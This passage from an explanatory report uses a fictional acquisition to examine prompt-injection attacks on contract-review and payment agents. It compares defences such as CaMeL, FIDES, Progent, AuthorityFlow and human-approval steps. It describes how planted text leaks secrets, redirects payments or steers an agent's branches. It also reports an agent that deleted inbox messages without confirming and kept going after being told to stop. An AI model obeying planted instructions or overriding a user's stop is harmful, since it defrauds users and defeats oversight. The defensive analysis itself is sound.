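The comparison takes computing time. PhantomLint averaged 68 seconds per conference paper on a laptop. At that rate, 6,000 documents would take nearly five days, though Harrow could divide the work among many computers. Liu and Ming built a faster scanner that checks a file's structure for techniques that make the visible page differ from the text software extracts. It averaged less than 0.3 seconds per academic paper, or less than half an hour for 6,000. It detected all 25 techniques in their own test files, but they had designed its rules for those techniques.

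Harrow would also need to allow for ordinary errors. Heimann and colleagues found stray spaces inside words in 90% of the private contracts they sampled and in all of those they sampled from the public set. If Harrow flagged every difference between file and page, it could flag almost every contract. It could start with differences that change the meaning of a term, such as an added "not" or a missing sentence in a termination clause.

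### Checking each answer against the contract

The page comparison can't catch a false statement in ordinary black type, because the file and the page match. For such statements, Heimann and colleagues suggest checking each answer against the text it cites. The easiest part is confirming that the quoted passage exists, as LEXI does, but this doesn't show that the passage supports the answer. Planted text can exploit that gap. One attack in their study told AI reviewers to cite only the planted section, so an agent that obeyed would give a false answer with a genuine quotation.

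Suppose Brightwell's customer contract falsely states that a separate agreement covers change of control. The agent reports that the contract has no change-of-control clause and quotes that statement. The quotation is accurate but doesn't support the answer, because it shows only that another document may contain the relevant terms. Harrow should treat the question as open until Brightwell produces the separate agreement. If Brightwell can't, someone needs to read the contract's termination terms closely.

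A second model could do some of this checking. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), models averaged between 86% and 97% accuracy at spotting legal claims that contradicted their source, depending on the type of contradiction. They did worst when a claim brought in a plausible legal authority that the source didn't cite. Llama 3.3 70B judged only 24% of those cases correctly. A checker may catch an answer that reverses the customer's right to leave, but miss a claim that rests on a document nobody has supplied.

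A correct citation also doesn't show how the model reached its answer. *Cited but Not Consulted* found that models named the right legal authority in at least two-thirds of their answers. But on contract questions, replacing that authority with an unrelated one changed the verdict only 43% to 50% of the time. Harrow can accept not knowing how the model reached its answer if a lawyer reads the cited clause and confirms that it supports the answer, because the contract's terms are what matter to the purchase.

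As with LEXI, an answer that no clause exists gives a lawyer no passage to check. *ContractEval* (2025) told models to reply "no related clause" when they found nothing relevant. A model that missed a clause because of planted text would give the same reply as one that correctly found nothing.

Systems also miss clauses when there is no attacker. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, tested an older model on 102 public contracts, set to find as many relevant passages as possible. The model still missed 471 of the 2,643 relevant passages. It returned about seven passages per question, and only a fifth of them matched what experts had marked. Current models may do much better, but a search broad enough to catch nearly every clause can still leave lawyers with a lot of irrelevant text.

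Harrow could make a missing clause easier to notice by asking for every event that lets the customer end the contract, with the passage for each, instead of asking whether the contract has a change-of-control clause. Kancelaria Skarbiec recommends specific questions whose answers a lawyer can compare with the text. Harrow could also ask the question about each section separately, so that a false statement on page 12 would not be in the prompt when the model read the termination clause on page 30. The model might misread a section that depends on definitions elsewhere, so Harrow would need to supply those too.

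If the section-by-section review found the customer's right to leave but the original review missed it, a lawyer could settle the conflict by reading one clause. If both reviews missed it, Harrow would see no conflict. But this customer provides a fifth of Brightwell's revenue, and a company with $60 million in sales has few contracts that large. Harrow's lawyers could read the termination terms of Brightwell's biggest customer contracts themselves, even where the agent has reported no problem.

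## Can an agent be built so that obeying does little harm?

Models still follow some planted instructions, and guards miss many of them. Some security researchers therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes gain control of the model, and try to limit what the attacker can then do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to meet this strict standard reliably, so they recommend building agents that can do less.

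Under such a design, writing more persuasive instructions doesn't help an attacker. If Harrow's contract reviewer can't send anything out, it can't leak the price limit, even if the model obeys every instruction it reads.

### Taking permissions away

Under the old security principle of least privilege, each program gets only the permissions its task requires. Harrow broke this principle by giving one agent access to the data room, Harrow's own files, email and payments. To review contracts, an agent only needs to read the data room and write an issues list. Harrow could use separate agents for the other jobs, as long as the reviewing agent can't pass requests to them the way Atlas passed requests to Amazon's shopping assistant.

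Giving the agent its user's permissions doesn't keep the harm small, because the deal team can open files that the contract review doesn't need. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says more generally that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is allowed to do there.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a quick test for the risk of data theft, which is whether an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had exploited this combination. The vendors fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the way data could be sent out. But a vendor can't do that for customers who connect tools from different companies, and sometimes a single tool has all three features. A connector for GitHub,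 the code-hosting site, could read public messages from strangers, open private code and publish what it found.

Harrow's agent has all three parts of the trifecta. Taking away the valuation memo would protect the price limit, but the agent would still hold private data, because Brightwell's contracts are confidential. A supplier could use a planted paragraph to request the prices that Brightwell pays competing suppliers. The agent can't avoid untrusted content either, so it has to lose its ways of communicating outside Harrow, including links and images in its answers.

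The trifecta concerns stolen data and doesn't cover a redirected payment. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. It allows an agent at most two of the following in one session: processing untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change something or communicate externally. If a task requires all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it. Harrow could divide its work like this:

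| Task | Reads untrusted text | Reaches private data or sensitive systems | Changes or sends something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research possible targets | Yes | No | Yes, through web searches and forms |
| Review the data room | Yes | Yes | No, it only writes a list for Harrow's lawyers |
| Prepare closing payments | No, only a payee list that staff have checked | Yes | Yes |
| Answer Brightwell's drafts | Yes | Yes | Only with supervision |

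The rule applies to a single session, meaning work that shares one prompt. A saved note could carry untrusted text from the research agent's session into the payment agent's, so Harrow would need to keep the two agents' memories separate.

Meta warns that the rule doesn't replace least privilege and doesn't address what it calls lower-consequence outcomes, such as misinformation in an agent's answer. Those outcomes can be expensive in an acquisition. The data-room reviewer in the table satisfies the Rule of Two but could still leave the change-of-control clause off the issues list and cost Harrow $24 million.

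### One model plans and another reads

Some tasks need both untrusted text and powerful tools. Privilege separation divides the system so that the part that reads the text can't take consequential actions. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed doing this with two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

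Suppose an analyst at Harrow asks for a summary of the latest email from Brightwell:

1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email.
2. The controller stores the email as VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller sends the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the analyst.

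The privileged model has managed the whole task without reading any of the email. A command hidden in the email reaches only the quarantined model, which has no tools to carry it out.

The controller can safely pass on an answer if it can check that the answer contains nothing unexpected. For example, if the quarantined model sorts a contract into one of LEXI's 72 document types, the controller can reject any answer that isn't one of the 72. An answer that passes can't contain a planted command, though planted text could still cause the model to choose the wrong type.

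Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that passes raw text to the privileged model would undo the protection. The quarantined model could also write an answer that tricks the user into copying confidential data to an attacker's website.

Two years later, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, described another weakness. In its example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes a sensible plan, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and text planted in the notes can get it to return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then carries out every step as planned and sends the document to the attacker.

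### How CaMeL works

The DeepMind researchers' answer was CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning"). It adds a written plan, labels and policies to the two models, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

The privileged model turns the user's request into a program, written in a restricted form of Python, before the system opens any untrusted material, so planted text can't add a step. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. When a line requires understanding some text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model and specifies the kind of answer it must return, such as an email address.

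The interpreter also labels every value in the program with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, then allows the call, blocks it or refers it to the user.

These labels serve the same purpose as Hardy's capabilities, because they attach permissions to the data itself, outside the model.

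### Tracing the leaked price limit

Suppose an analyst asks Harrow's agent to list the changes in Brightwell's latest draft and email the list to the deal team. The privileged model might write this plan:

```
draft = get_latest_draft()
changes = ask_quarantined_model("List the changes", draft)
send_email(to=deal_team, body=changes)
```

As before, the draft contains a hidden request for the board's highest price. The quarantined model may try to obey, but it can't open the valuation memo or send an email, and no line of the plan opens the memo. The attack therefore fails without any policy having to block it, though the deal team may, at worst, receive a misleading list.

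The policy becomes important when the task itself involves the price limit. Suppose the analyst asks the agent to compare the draft's price with Harrow's limit and send the comparison to Harrow's outside lawyer, whose address is in the draft. The plan is now:

```
draft = get_latest_draft()
memo = open_file("valuation memo")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find our lawyer's address", draft)
note = ask_quarantined_model("Compare price and limit", draft, memo)
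send_email(to=address, body=note)
```

The attacker has replaced the lawyer's address in the draft with another one. Harrow's labels might look like this:

| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| draft | Brightwell | Deal team, Brightwell |
| memo | Harrow | Deal team |
| address | Brightwell | Deal team, Brightwell |
| note | Harrow and Brightwell | Deal team |

The comparison draws on both documents, so only people who may read both may read it:

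{deal team, Brightwell} ∩ {deal team} = {deal team}

When the program reaches its last line, the interpreter checks whether the recipient is trusted. The address came from Brightwell's draft, so this check fails and the email doesn't go out. Harrow could add a second check on the contents. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, express it as a rule about two sets. If R is everyone who would receive the message and S is everyone allowed to read it, the call may run only if:

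R ⊆ S

Here R is the attacker and S is the deal team, so the second check fails too. Neither check depends on what the hidden text says or whether it influenced the model. However, Willison notes that CaMeL can be set to request the user's approval for an unknown address, in which case the protection depends on the analyst's answer.

CaMeL would also stop the email if nobody had tampered with the draft, because the lawyer's real address would still have come from Brightwell. To send it, the analyst would have to take the address from Harrow's own contact list, and Harrow would have to add the lawyer to the people allowed to read the memo.

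Harrow's offers raise a similar problem, because any figure the agent works out from the memo inherits the memo's label, and the agent can't send it to Brightwell. Harrow could have a person choose the figure, such as $122 million, and type it into the request. The number would then come from the user and carry no restriction from the memo. The agent also couldn't give away the limit by offering $134 million, since it would no longer choose the price. But Costa and colleagues treat users' requests as public by default, so an analyst who typed the limit itself into a request would remove its protection.

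### FIDES and labels that change during the task

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system that uses the same kinds of label. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both CaMeL and FIDES as versions of the dual-model pattern. The main difference is that CaMeL writes the whole program at the start, while FIDES chooses one action at a time and can take some results into account.

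FIDES keeps a label for everything its planning model has read. When a tool returns something less trusted, FIDES stores it under a variable name to keep it out of the planning model's context. The planning model can open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted, and policies may block many of its later tool calls.

Costa and colleagues also let the planning model learn a small amount from untrusted text. A quarantined model can answer yes or no, or choose from a fixed list, and a policy can allow the agent to act on that answer. For example, when a supply agreement refers to a price schedule in another file, Harrow could have the quarantined model choose the file from a list of those in the data room. Planted text might get the agent to open the wrong Brightwell file, but not Harrow's valuation memo, because the memo isn't on the list.

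Several short answers can still reveal a secret together. If Brightwell knows that Harrow's limit is one of 32 whole-million amounts, a yes-or-no answer to "Is it above this figure?" can halve the possibilities. Five such answers can identify the limit, since 2⁵ = 32. Harrow would need to restrict both the number and the length of answers about its price that leave the company.

The formal guarantee in FIDES has a similar gap. It covers confidential data that the agent copies into a message or another visible place, but not what an observer can infer from which actions the agent takes. Suppose the agent accepts any price below the limit immediately and asks the board about anything higher. Brightwell could work out the limit by noticing which proposals cause a delay, even though the agent never sends the figure. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would prevent the agent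 from doing almost anything visible after reading confidential data.

### Progent and rules about tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is easier to add to an existing agent. It sits between the agent and its tools, checks each call against rules about the tool's name and parameters, and blocks any call that no rule allows. For example, a rule might let Harrow's agent send email only to the deal team.

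A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the task proceeds. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. At first, the agent is only allowed to search for that email. The list requires reading other emails and posting a summary on Slack, so the model proposes adding those permissions.

A separate program checks whether each proposed change would give the agent any new permissions. If the change only narrows them, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval. One email in the example contains a command to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if that command leads the model that writes the rules to propose permission to send email, the approver can refuse it. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of changes needed approval.

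On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents remained about as useful in both tests. Shi and colleagues also showed it working with LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two widely used toolkits for building agents.

The protection depends on the approver, and one of Progent's settings approves every request automatically. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people can make mistakes when writing policies by hand, and that Progent doesn't address attacks on the text of an answer. Progent's rules also check the parameters of a call without tracing where their contents came from. If Harrow allows emails to Brightwell's lawyers, Progent may let through an email that contains the price limit, whereas a system with labels could block it.

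### Simpler patterns

A company can get some of these benefits without tracking labels. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs, including the dual-model pattern and using a written program, as in CaMeL.

In the most restrictive design, the model only chooses from a list of ready-made actions and never sees the results. This suits a customer-service bot that sends people to the right page, but it can't review a contract. A looser version fixes the list of tool calls before the agent reads anything. An assistant told to send today's schedule to the user's boss could then read the calendar and write one email. Text planted in the calendar couldn't make it write to anyone else, but could change what the email says.

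Another pattern removes the user's message from the prompt before the model writes its answer. This can help when the message contains an injection, for example because an analyst pasted in a clause from one of Brightwell's contracts.

The pattern best suited to a data room gives each document to a separate model with no tools. Each model returns a restricted answer, such as a date or a yes or no, and software combines the answers. A malicious document can then corrupt only its own entry. If one model instead read all 6,000 documents in a single long task, an instruction in a supplier's contract to leave change-of-control clauses out of the review might also affect the entry for Brightwell's largest customer.

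This makes some legal questions harder. An amendment or side letter in a separate file may change a contract, so Harrow would have to give the model all the files that belong to that contract. Planted text in any of them could then affect the model's answer about it.

The designs with more machinery give different guarantees, each with its own assumptions:

| Design | What it prevents | What it depends on |
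|---|---|---|
| Dual-model pattern | Planted text choosing the agent's actions | No untrusted text reaching the planning model |
| CaMeL | The same, and tool calls that violate policies about the source and readers of data | Correct labels and policies, and a request that contains no planted text |
| FIDES | Consequential actions in an untrusted context, and direct leaks to people who may not read the data | Correct labels and policies |
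| Progent | Tool calls outside the current rules | Sound first rules and careful approval of wider ones |

### How much work gets done?

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Attacks succeeded in 152 test cases against an ordinary agent and in none against FIDES with its policies switched on. With the policies off, 21 attacks succeeded, because the planning model could then open untrusted text and act on it.

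Costa and colleagues got their result of zero with labels that matched the attacks perfectly, because they marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. Harrow could approximate these labels by treating everything from outside the company as untrusted. Costa and colleagues also excluded some cases that AgentDojo had scored as successful attacks, including attacks that only altered text. An attack that made an agent miss a clause would be of this kind.

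They report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that basic agent was subject to policy checks too. Compared with an agent that had no protection, FIDES completed far fewer tasks:

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
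| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Across the four settings, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of tasks without protection and 42% with policies, while FIDES completed 50%. Some failures happened because GPT-4o confused variable names or opened data it didn't need. A better model makes fewer of these mistakes, and FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

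In other failures, the policy worked as intended. Many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it. Reading the file made the agent's context untrusted, so FIDES blocked the payment. A better model can't fix that without violating the policy. Harrow's closing payments work the same way, because the payment details arrive in documents and emails from other people.

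The loss should be smaller in contract review. Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks that take the same actions whatever the data contains from tasks in which the next action depends on the data. Asking the same questions about every contract is mostly the first kind of task. So were 95% of the office tasks, but only 56% of the banking tasks. Harrow might therefore lose little by using a restricted design for the data room, but much more by using one for negotiation.

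Willison quotes CaMeL's designers as claiming that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test, with 144 new cases built on top of AgentDojo. CaMeL with policies let through only one attack, but when there was no attacker it completed just 43.75% of the tasks, compared with 90.28% for the same model without protection. Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival defence. Their cases also require the agent to use outside information in its tool calls, which is where CaMeL is most restrictive, so the loss would probably be smaller on a more ordinary mix of tasks.

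### Agents that use a screen

CaMeL's method is harder to apply to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking, as one might in a data room or on a bank's website. The planning model has to decide in advance where to click, but it isn't allowed to see the screen.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the planning model write a program with branches for everything it expects might happen. For example, the program might use the quarantined model to check whether a cookie notice is covering the page, and close the notice if it is. These plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

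Foerster and colleagues say the design retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure counts a task as complete if any of five attempts succeeds. On the same 109 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 28.4% at the first attempt. Harrow would benefit from repeated attempts only if it could recognise the successful one, and some actions, such as payments, can't be tried five times.

Planted text can't add a new step to these plans, but an attacker can influence which branch the program takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their demonstration, an advertisement looked like a cookie notice. The program had a legitimate instruction to find and close such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. They then tested two defenses, comparing the picture of the page with its underlying code and using another model as a check.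 Each defense failed to stop some versions of the attack.

Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies because a rule about a click at certain coordinates is of little use if the same click could close a notice or send money. But software can check the recipient named in a command to send an email. Harrow would do better to connect its agent to the data room through commands of that kind than to let it operate the website.

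### The right payment to the wrong account

An agent can choose the correct action and still fill in a false detail. Wang and colleagues call this parameter poisoning. In one of their examples, a user asks for a bank transfer to an existing payee, and text from an attacker supplies a different account number. The agent sends the money to the attacker's account, although the bank's record of the payee hasn't changed.

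The attack worked in 93.06% of the 144 cases on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, and in 57.64% on GPT-4o. Many existing defences helped only a little because they were designed to catch new instructions or unexpected actions. With spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, the attack still succeeded in 69.44% of cases on Qwen.

Wang and colleagues' own defence, AuthorityFlow, checks where each detail came from. Before the agent proposes a tool call, AuthorityFlow uses the request to decide which sources may determine which facts. It then fixes those decisions so that later text can't change them. When the agent proposes a call, AuthorityFlow traces each parameter to the evidence behind it. For a fact f and its evidence E, the test is:

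V(f) = S(E, f) ∧ A(E, f)

S is 1 if the evidence supports the fact, and A is 1 if the task allows that source to determine it. The symbol ∧ means that both must be true.

Suppose Harrow asks its agent to pay each shareholder using the account number on their signed form. A fraudster then emails a new account number. The email clearly states the number, so S = 1. But the request named the signed forms as the source, so A = 0 and AuthorityFlow blocks the payment. If Harrow had asked the agent to use whatever account number the shareholder's latest email gave, AuthorityFlow would have allowed the payment.

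AuthorityFlow cut the attack success rate on Qwen to 9.03%, or 13 of 144 cases, while the agent still completed 82.64% of its normal tasks. CaMeL allowed only one successful attack, but the agent completed about half as many normal tasks. AuthorityFlow relies on a language model to interpret the request and trace the evidence, so it can't guarantee protection. Using Llama 3.3 for those jobs raised the attack success rate to 24.31%. Wang and colleagues report no test against attackers who adapted to AuthorityFlow.

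A nine per cent failure rate would be poor for a $120 million payment, and Harrow makes so few closing payments that it could tolerate a stricter system that blocks more of them. Both systems need an accurate record to check against. In the 2022 merger case, according to the foundations' lawsuit, the defendants changed the list of payees to match the hackers' form. If Harrow's staff did the same, the account number would come from an approved source and the payment would pass both checks. Harrow therefore also has to control who can change the list.

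### A false summary stays false

Privilege separation limits what an agent does with a false statement but doesn't correct it. Costa and colleagues describe an agent that summarises three emails and posts the summary on Slack. One email contains an instruction to produce an empty summary. FIDES can guarantee that the email doesn't change where the message goes, but the quarantined model may still return an empty summary.

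They suggest a stricter policy that also requires a message's contents to come from trusted sources. This policy would stop Harrow's agent from passing on anything it learned from the data room, because outsiders wrote everything in it.

The missed clause is the same problem with more money at stake. The quarantined model may rely on the contract's false statement about a separate agreement and report that there is no change-of-control clause. CaMeL would correctly label this answer as coming from an untrusted contract but still let the agent add it to the issues list, so the list would be wrong even though every policy had worked. Harrow would have to find the error by checking answers against the contracts.

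Labels could help with that checking by showing a lawyer which files each answer drew on. If an entry about the customer's termination rights drew on a supplier's letter, for example, it would deserve a closer look.

### Who writes the policies?

Someone has to decide which sources to trust, who may read each file and which tool calls need a check. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that this burdens users, and Willison says it makes him "deeply nervous", because even he finds access policies hard to think through. At Harrow, the lawyers know who may see the valuation memo and the IT staff know how an email tool works, but probably neither group knows both.

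Harrow could start with two cautious defaults, which would let only the deal team read its own files on the purchase and treat anything written outside the company as untrusted. The first default would cover copies of the price limit that nobody thinks to label, and the second should still apply to Brightwell's files after closing.

Strict defaults also block useful work, and staff who can't finish a task may ask for wider permissions. If Harrow grants those permissions permanently, the agent may gradually regain the access the design removed. Granting them only for the task at hand would limit this.

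The published results for CaMeL, FIDES and Progent come from research software running on benchmarks, so they don't show how well a commercial agent would resist prompt injection. Google and Microsoft researchers have released the code for CaMeL and FIDES, but that doesn't show that any product uses it. Meta presents its examples of the Rule of Two as hypothetical. Some products impose simpler limits. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode restricts the ways data can leave ChatGPT, and Datasite limits a connected assistant to files its user is allowed to see. Neither limit separates the model that reads a document from the model that chooses the next action.

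A law firm buying a contract-review tool should ask the vendor whether the model that reads the contracts can also call tools. If it can, the firm should ask what software checks each call before it runs, and whether that software tracks where the recipient's address or account number came from.

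## When does human approval stop an attack?

Several of these designs handle their hardest cases with an approval step, a point at which the system stops until a person confirms a specified action. CaMeL can ask the user about an unknown address, Progent asks before widening an agent's permissions, and the Rule of Two requires supervision for the riskiest tasks.

An approval step can stop an attack only if the person sees the exact action that will run, has some information the attacker didn't supply, has the time and authority to refuse, and is asked before the action takes effect. In the 2022 merger fraud, the paying agent questioned the hackers' form, but according to the lawsuit the payment went ahead in the rush to close the deal.

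### Approving, reviewing and watching

A person can approve a single action, such as sending an email, before the agent takes it. A person can also review a finished piece of work, such as the issues list, but this helps only if it happens before someone relies on that work. A third option is to watch the agent as it runs, with every step going ahead unless the person intervenes. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency calls this "human-on-the-loop".

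Approval steps could help Harrow stop the leaked price limit and the redirected payment, because both usually require the agent to send something. The missed clause involves no suspicious action, and an analyst who approved saving the issues list wouldn't learn what it left out, so Harrow has to rely on review to catch the omission.

Watching an agent work is the weakest of these protections when the harm takes only a moment. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cybersecurity agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. People also look away. One of the 12 regular AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Reading the result afterwards may not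 help, because an attack can leave no trace in the agent's final answer.

### What current products ask

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a ChatGPT check called Safe Url, which looks for cases where the agent would send information from the conversation to a third party. When it finds one, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. The check also applies when OpenAI's Atlas browser opens a page or when Deep Research runs a search.

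Showing the data an agent would send is much better than asking whether it may open a link. If planted text got Harrow's agent to put the board's price limit into a web address, an analyst would see the figure and might wonder why a website needed it. But OpenAI promises only to prevent quiet leaks through the address itself, not that the page at that address is truthful, so Safe Url wouldn't help against a false account number coming into Harrow.

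*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes several points at which Google's browser agent asks for the user's approval. The agent needs confirmation before it opens banking or medical sites and before it signs in with a saved password. Before a purchase, a payment or a message, it "will try to pause" and either get permission or have the user complete the step. The user can also follow a log of the agent's work and take over at any time.

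Chrome uses a fixed list to identify banking and medical sites, so planted text can't stop it from asking the user for approval there. For other important actions, a model has to judge whether approval is needed, and it may judge badly after reading hostile text. Google also uses a separate model to block actions that don't serve the user's goal, and keeps web content away from that model. It would probably block a purchase the user didn't request, but might allow a requested payment to the wrong account.

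An agent may not ask for approval even when it has been told to. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and continued after she told it to stop. Harrow would need software that holds an email or payment until someone approves it.

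The answer also has to reach that software through a channel that text in a document cannot reach. OpenAI reproduces a 2025 attack email which claimed that the reader's AI assistant already had full authorisation to retrieve and process employee data. The attack worked 50% of the time in testing. If Harrow's system accepted approval as text in the prompt, it could mistake a forged approval in a contract for a real one. A button outside the conversation would avoid this.

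Anthropic has reduced how often its agents ask for human approval. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier blocks actions it flags as risky and lets the rest run. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

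*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control. According to Yan's summary of the findings, users often have to choose between repeated approvals and automated review that they can't inspect.

### How often do people catch a bad action?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the new default with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. They did coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

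Adding the testers' decisions to auto mode would have raised the combined rate only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six commands that auto mode allowed.

Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code. Harrow's staff would probably take more care over a closing payment. But the testers could see the danger in the command, whereas a false account number looks just like a real one. Testers who clicked quickly may also have reached 50 prompts sooner, so tiredness may not explain the whole decline.

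This decline is usually called approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goals while also judging whether each of an agent's steps is accurate and safe. Anthropic found that in ordinary use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most prompts concern safe commands, so careful users would also approve nearly all of them, and users may reject a safe plan because they dislike it. Still, the gap suggests that people think harder about one plan than about a long series of commands.

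With a design such as CaMeL, planted text can't influence the plan that the user approves. But the plan may only say that the agent will look up an account number, so approving it doesn't confirm that the number is correct.

Some approval prompts don't show what the person is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving AI agents and files, and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

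People also approve unrequested actions that they can understand. Yan had participants from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly about the trip. The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed these seven 40.3% of the time. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, about eight seconds each.

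Part of that 40.3% comes from a harmless call to the airport, which 30 of the 34 allowed. Without it, the rate is 32%. The study had no outside attacker and no real money, and some participants may have wanted the $25 lounge pass. The study is therefore better evidence that people accept extra actions that sound helpful than that they overlook obvious theft. An attacker could exploit this by asking for something that sounds helpful.

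Another 35 participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than participants who reviewed each action individually. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule brought up an action that the participant had earlier said the assistant should never take, and the participant approved it in 24 of them. Participants felt in control whichever system they used. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment, but found a similar result among the original participants, who were randomly assigned.

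People also miss faults when they review finished work. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 programmers an agent whose code sometimes had a fault that the supplied checks didn't detect. The programmers had been told that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 faults. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed (79%), they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

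This result fits automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations without checking them. Of these experiments, this one is also the closest to Harrow's missed clause. A lawyer could read a tidy issues list, find that every quotation was genuine, and feel confident that nothing was missing. Harrow would learn little about the review from that confidence, but might learn more from how long the lawyer spent on the contracts.

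A visible failure made the programmers more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases involved only six people, and the programmers did no better overall after seeing a visible failure than before. If Harrow's staff caught one planted instruction in March, the firm couldn't count on them still being alert in June.

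None of these experiments tested finance staff approving a large payment under their company's own procedures. Those staff would have more reason to refuse, but they would also face a closing deadline and already expect to make the payment.

### Checking the redirected payment

Suppose one of Brightwell's shareholders is due $3 million, and a fraudster posing as the shareholder emails Harrow a new account number. Harrow's agent puts the number into the payment and asks the treasurer to approve it. Its summary includes the shareholder's name, the amount, the account number and a statement that the shareholder has confirmed the details.

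The treasurer sees the real payment before it goes out and has the authority to stop it, but can't detect the fraud from the screen because the account number and its supposed confirmation both came from the fraudster. Even if the agent's summary reports the email accurately, reading it more carefully wouldn't help, because the treasurer needs something independent to compare the account number with.

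| Check | What the person or software compares the number with | Independent of the planted text? |
|---|---|---|
| Click on the agent's summary | Nothing except the email's claim | No |
| Second approver who reads the same summary | Nothing except the email's claim | No |
| Second approver who opens the original signed form | The number on the form | Yes, if the fraudster didn't supply the form |
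| Call to a known number | What the shareholder says | Yes, if Harrow had the phone number before the email |
| Bank-account record the agent can't edit | Details that staff checked earlier | Yes, unless someone updates the record from the email |

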